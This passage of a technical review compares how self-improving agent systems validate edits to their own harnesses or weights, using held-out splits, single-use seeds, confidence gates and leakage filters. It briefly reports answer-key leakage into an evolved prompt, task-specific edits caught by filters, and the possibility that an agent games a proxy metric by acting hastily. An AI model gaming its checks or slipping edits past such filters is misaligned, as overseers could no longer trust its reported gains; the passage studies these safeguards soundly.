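2. A filter refuses any proposal that copies facts from those episodes.
3. The remaining proposals run on the development episodes. One passes if the behaviour it predicted appears in three of six episodes and no score collapses.
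4. The candidate and the current harness both run on new seeds that nothing in the search has used before.
5. The loop receives the decision and the mean score, but no transcripts or scores for single episodes. It never uses those seeds again.

Over four rounds, the loop processed 54 proposals, used 21 validation seeds and accepted two bundles of changes. The average test score rose from 47.6 with the original GAM to 59.8. The gains in the three test repetitions were 7.0, 12.0 and 17.5 points. The researchers had accidentally taken all the development episodes from one of the benchmark's three environments, a grid world, so half of the test episodes were of kinds not used in the search. On the grid episodes, Vestrum scored 70.8 and GAM 56.5, which implies a gain of about ten points on the others.

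Single-use seeds remove the problem of adaptive reuse. Whatever a score reveals about its seeds, they are never used to evaluate another version, so the ordinary error bound for a version fixed in advance applies to every comparison. Returning the mean is harmless for the same reason. However, the number of tasks grows with the number of decisions. Parashar and colleagues estimate that the search ran 18 development episodes and 42 validation episodes, the latter because both harnesses had to run on all 21 seeds. Most benchmarks can't use this method because they can't generate new tasks, such as real software bugs, on request.

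A new seed also doesn't give an entirely new task, because UltraHorizon's episodes all draw on one library of rules. A harness that had memorised the library would do well on any seed. Each round used only about five seeds, so a few lucky episodes could explain why one admitted bundle scored 33.3 on validation when the harness it replaced scored 26.7. The test results are much better evidence that the bundles helped.

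### A rule for two splits

Self-Harness does not need new tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had a language model rewrite the harness that it runs in, without help from a stronger model. The model sees summaries of recurring failures on a held-in split, but no records from the held-out split. Each proposed edit then runs on both splits, twice per task. If Δin and Δho are the changes in the number of passes on the two splits, the system accepts the edit only if

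Δin ≥ 0, Δho ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

The rule rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one split but loses one on the other, even though the total rises. The researchers ran the loop with three models on three benchmarks. AppWorld, the only benchmark new to this report, has an agent carry out tasks across several simulated apps. The table gives pass rates in percent for the starting and final harnesses.

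| Benchmark | Model | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
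| | Qwen3.5-35B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Both splits improved in all nine cases, which is less impressive than it looks because the rule rejects any edit that measures worse on either split. The held-out split is also a selection set. Its tasks were used to judge every candidate in every round and then to produce the published held-out results, so those results are inflated because the selected candidates scored well partly by luck. MiniMax M2.5's held-out gain on Terminal-Bench, nine more passes in 42 attempts, was three times its held-in gain, which is odd when all the evidence for the edits came from the held-in tasks. But GLM-5's rise from 41 to 78 percent on 90 AppWorld tasks is far too large to be luck.

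An edit that makes no real difference has roughly an even chance of not lowering the score on each split, so this rule accepts it a little more than one time in four. A rule that only required a higher score on a single split would accept it nearly half the time. The second split therefore helps, but a long search with several proposals per round will still accept many edits that do nothing.

### Falling back to the plain agent

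*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) presents RSEA, which is designed to return its starting agent when no change helps. The starting agent uses ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. RSEA keeps the loop unchanged and evolves a short text placed before each task, containing a strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures.

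The rule keeps two versions of the text, a working copy and the best so far. A new version becomes the working copy if it does at least as well as the old one on a validation set, so the search can accept changes that leave the score the same. It becomes the best version only if it scores strictly higher than the current best. The best version starts as the empty text, which is plain ReAct, so the system returns plain ReAct if nothing beats it. Only the best version goes on to the test.

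Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with methods that don't check their text on held-out tasks before using it. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites one set of notes as it works through the tasks, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) collects procedures from successful runs.

| Method | Held-out check | ALFWorld (%) | τ-bench (%) | WebShop (mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | nothing to check | 64.6 | 41.7 | 0.429 |
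| Dynamic Cheatsheet | none | 70.7 | 36.7 | 0.136 |
| AWM | none | 65.4 | 51.7 | 0.460 |
| RSEA | strict | 69.3 | 40.0 | 0.437 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet had the best result on the ALFWorld household chores and by far the worst on the WebShop shopping tasks, where its notes made a capable agent much worse. Every text that RSEA wrote for WebShop did worse than plain ReAct on validation, so RSEA returned the empty text. The scores of 0.437 and 0.429 therefore come from effectively the same agent.

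RSEA never fell significantly below ReAct, but two of the comparisons could only have detected a large drop. RSEA solved one task fewer than ReAct out of 60 on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and one fewer out of 30 on GAIA, a set of questions that need web search and other tools. In a paired test, the difference would have been significant only if RSEA had failed at least six tasks that ReAct solved and solved none that ReAct failed, a drop of at least 10 points on τ-bench and 20 on GAIA. The gate can also let useless text through. On τ-bench, RSEA's validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 during the search, but the result did no better than ReAct on the test.

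Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more for reliability than the kind of text a method evolves. Their table doesn't clearly support this, because AWM has no gate and did best on two of the three benchmarks shown. Removing the gate from RSEA also did little damage on ALFWorld. Without a held-out split, the system scored 100 percent on the tasks it used for selection and 66.7 percent on the test. With the gate it scored 67.3 percent on the test, and ReAct scored 63.6 percent in the same experiment. The ungated agent's selection score was far too high, but the agent was about as good as the gated one, which fits the mixed results Ding and colleagues got from selecting by a hidden score. The WebShop collapse is a better argument for a gate, as protection against an occasional severe failure.

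### Deciding that a gain is real

All three systems compare the new version with the old one on the same tasks, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. Suppose two versions each pass about half of 100 tasks and disagree on 20 of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.20/100), or about 4.5 points. If each version had run on its own 100 tasks, it would be about 7.1 points. For their published comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which takes only the tasks where the two versions' results differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would.

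An acceptance rule can also require a margin. The Ladder does this for leaderboards, and recent agent systems have their own versions. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) ranks harnesses for text-based games by their mean score minus half a standard error, which penalises a version whose good average depends on a few erratic runs. The penalty is mild, since it gives only about 69 percent confidence that the true mean is higher than the penalised score. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) first measures the noise by scoring the unchanged harness several times, then allows a candidate to fall below the best score so far by no more than the width of that noise band. This stops the search from getting steadily worse through many small losses, but it doesn't establish that any particular change is an improvement.

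Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a rule that does, under stated conditions. They start by separating the tasks that the current agent fails from those it already does well:

- Z is the current agent's failure rate.
- L is the gain from failed tasks, which is Z times the average improvement on them.
- D is the average size of the change on the other tasks, counting rises and falls alike.

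The overall gain is then at least L − (1 − Z)D, because in the worst case every change on the previously successful tasks is a loss. Their two-gate rule estimates these quantities on validation tasks, and accepts a change if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ, the estimate of D is at most a threshold δ, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

where Z is also an estimate and each ε is the error allowed for one of the three.

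The guarantee is that the probability of the system adopting a change with a true gain below Δ is at most β, which depends on the chosen error bounds. If the values of β over a whole run add up to no more than 5 percent, then with at least 95 percent probability the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the Δs of all the adopted changes, even though later changes depend on earlier ones. Among other conditions, the guarantee requires validation tasks that represent what users ask for, and new reference data after each adoption.

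The rule is strict when the errors are realistic. Suppose the failure rate is 40 percent, the allowed change δ on the successful tasks is 5 points, and the errors are 2 points in L, 2 in Z and 3 in D. A change that adds 8 points to the overall score by fixing failures then has Δ = 8 − 2 − 0.62 × (5 + 3), or about 1 point. The rule rejects any such change that adds less than about 7 points, largely because it assumes every change does the full 5 points of allowed damage. Cai and colleagues' second rule subtracts only the loss a change actually caused, plus error. If the measured loss were 1 point and the errors stayed the same, the guaranteed gain would be about 3.5 points.

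Cai and colleagues also tried this kind of validation on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and it missed most of the apparent improvements. They generated 288 changes, and only two passed with 48 validation tasks per setting. When they later ran every change three times on separate audit tasks, between 26 and 39 percent met the target, depending on how the changes had been generated. Some of those must have been lucky, since the audit sets had only 56 tasks and the intervals around these shares are very wide. But the rule rejected at least one real improvement. That change had added 14.6 points from failed tasks on validation, or seven of the 48 tasks, but its lower confidence limit was 3.8 points and the target was 5. Further runs put its overall gain on the audit set at 5.6 points or more.

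Validation gets harder as an agent improves, because the remaining gains shrink. Cai and colleagues prove that the minimum amount of evaluation needed grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance between the agent's score and a perfect one. They also show that a design with on the order of 1/u² runs and 1/u² tasks is sufficient. With that design, halving the distance requires about four times as many of each.

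### One confirmation on 256 reserved tasks

An arrangement that takes fewer resources is to let the agent test freely on practice tasks and give it one look at a reserved set. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this for an agent that edits its model's weights, not its harness. The agent is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model doing ALFWorld chores. In sessions called nights, it reads its own records, writes a small change to its weights and compares the changed copy with the unchanged version on the same practice tasks and random seeds. The system labels any difference within two standard errors as noise.

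The successful night included 13 such tests. If each test of a useless edit has about a 2.3 percent chance of looking clearly good, at least one of 13 independent tests will look clearly good about a quarter of the time. So the agent then gets a single confirmation test, on 256 tasks that it could not request earlier. It keeps the edit if the targeted fault has clearly become rarer and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

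Over four nights the agent kept one edit, which it made on the second night. In the confirmation on the reserved tasks, this edit reduced the share of wasted steps, in which the model ran out of tokens before choosing an action, by 6.3 percentage points. In the researchers' own held-out evaluation, it reduced wasted steps by 6.4 points and raised the share of completed tasks from 41.6 to 45.2 percent. The agent found nothing worth confirming on the first and third nights. On the fourth, it withdrew an edit that had looked good in practice but showed no improvement in the confirmation.

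Wasted steps are a much more precise measure than completed tasks because they occur many times in each episode. On the held-out tasks, the two versions had different outcomes in about 27 percent of paired episodes. At that rate, the standard error on 256 tasks is about 3.3 points, so a real gain of 3.6 points in completed tasks would have less than a one in five chance of measuring above two standard errors. But a team can only use wasted steps if it is confident that they track what it wants, and the agent could in principle have reduced them by acting hastily. The requirement that completed tasks not clearly fall is a weak guard against that, because a small fall would also be hard to detect.

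The confirmation is also one-time only within a night, since later nights may reuse its tasks. Fan and colleagues set aside 300 tasks for confirmations, so unless they drew a new reserve each night, the second and fourth nights' confirmations shared at least 212 tasks. Using the same tasks for two confirmations does little harm, but using them for a hundred would bring back the problem of adaptive reuse.

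### A verdict without a reason

When a change fails on hidden tasks, the meta-agent learns only that it failed. For example, Vestrum rejected a check that replayed withheld observations before the agent settled on an answer. The version with the check scored 26.7 on validation, compared with 53.3 for the version without it. The meta-agent could see that the score had halved, but not which episodes went wrong or whether the idea or its implementation was to blame.

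Vestrum makes up for some of this with a file of lessons, which it writes from what happened on the development tasks and reads before proposing anything new. On a set of hard Terminal-Bench tasks, the third round of the search gained 16 development checks with the lessons from the first two rounds and 10 without them. Parashar and colleagues ran each version of the search only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The file also carries a risk, because on Terminal-Bench, once a type of proposal has failed twice, later rounds cannot try it again. If the failures happen only on hidden tasks, this can rule out a good idea that had a small bug or was merely unlucky.

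### Refusing edits before they run

A filter that reads the proposed edit reveals nothing about the held-out tasks, because it doesn't use them. In Vestrum's filter, a program searches the edit for names, symbols, file paths and constants that belong to a particular task, and a language model reviews what the edit does and when it applies. The edit may contain a procedure, such as how to find out which convention a file format follows, but not an answer taken from a development task. Because the filter acts before anything runs, a refused edit uses no episodes and never gets an inflated score that later rounds would build on.

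The danger is real when there are only a few development tasks. Parashar and colleagues also ran GEPA, a method for evolving prompts, on the same data, and had to discard one run because a candidate's prompt contained the answer key. On PathBench, in which an agent labels cell types in tissue samples, Vestrum's reviewer rejected 5 of 19 proposals for being specific to the development samples, but it allowed reference tables built from those samples' labels. Accuracy on other sections of the same tissue slide rose from 67.5 to 77.8 percent, but nobody has tested the tables on a different slide.

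There is little evidence that the filter itself improves results. Parashar and colleagues removed it only together with two other parts of the system, and the gain on development checks then fell from 3 to 2. In their comparison of similar systems, they report that RRSI's critic rejected one of the 38 edits it screened.

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The system evolves a coding harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and keeps a round's result if it scores higher on those same tasks. It has no hidden selection set and relies instead on a "generalization gate", a set of rules in the meta-agent's instructions that ban task identifiers, test names, private symbols and code that looks for words found only in certain tasks. Before writing anything, the meta-agent must also consider whether the change would help with a software library it has never seen.

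They added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each resulting version on the other 450 tasks. Agentic Harness Engineering, in the last row, has no such gate.

| System | 50 visible tasks (%) | 450 unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| Evolution with the gate | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Plus the agent's own reports on using the harness | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| Plus separate tracks for code and guidance, then merged | 66.0 | 60.4 |
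| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0 | 54.7 |

With the gate, most of the improvement carried over to unseen tasks. But the ablation didn't include the same loop without the gate, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 51.6 to 58.4 percent came from evolving the harness and how much from filtering the edits. Agentic Harness Engineering, the closest comparison, gained only 3.1 points on the unseen tasks, but it differs in other ways too.

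In the third row, the gate was still in force, but the score on the visible tasks rose by 4 points while the score on the unseen tasks fell by 2.6. The fall is only slightly larger than one standard error, but it is consistent with overfitting. A filter can catch an edit that mentions a task, but a general-sounding rule, like the warning about long patches, can still work better on 50 particular tasks than on the rest.
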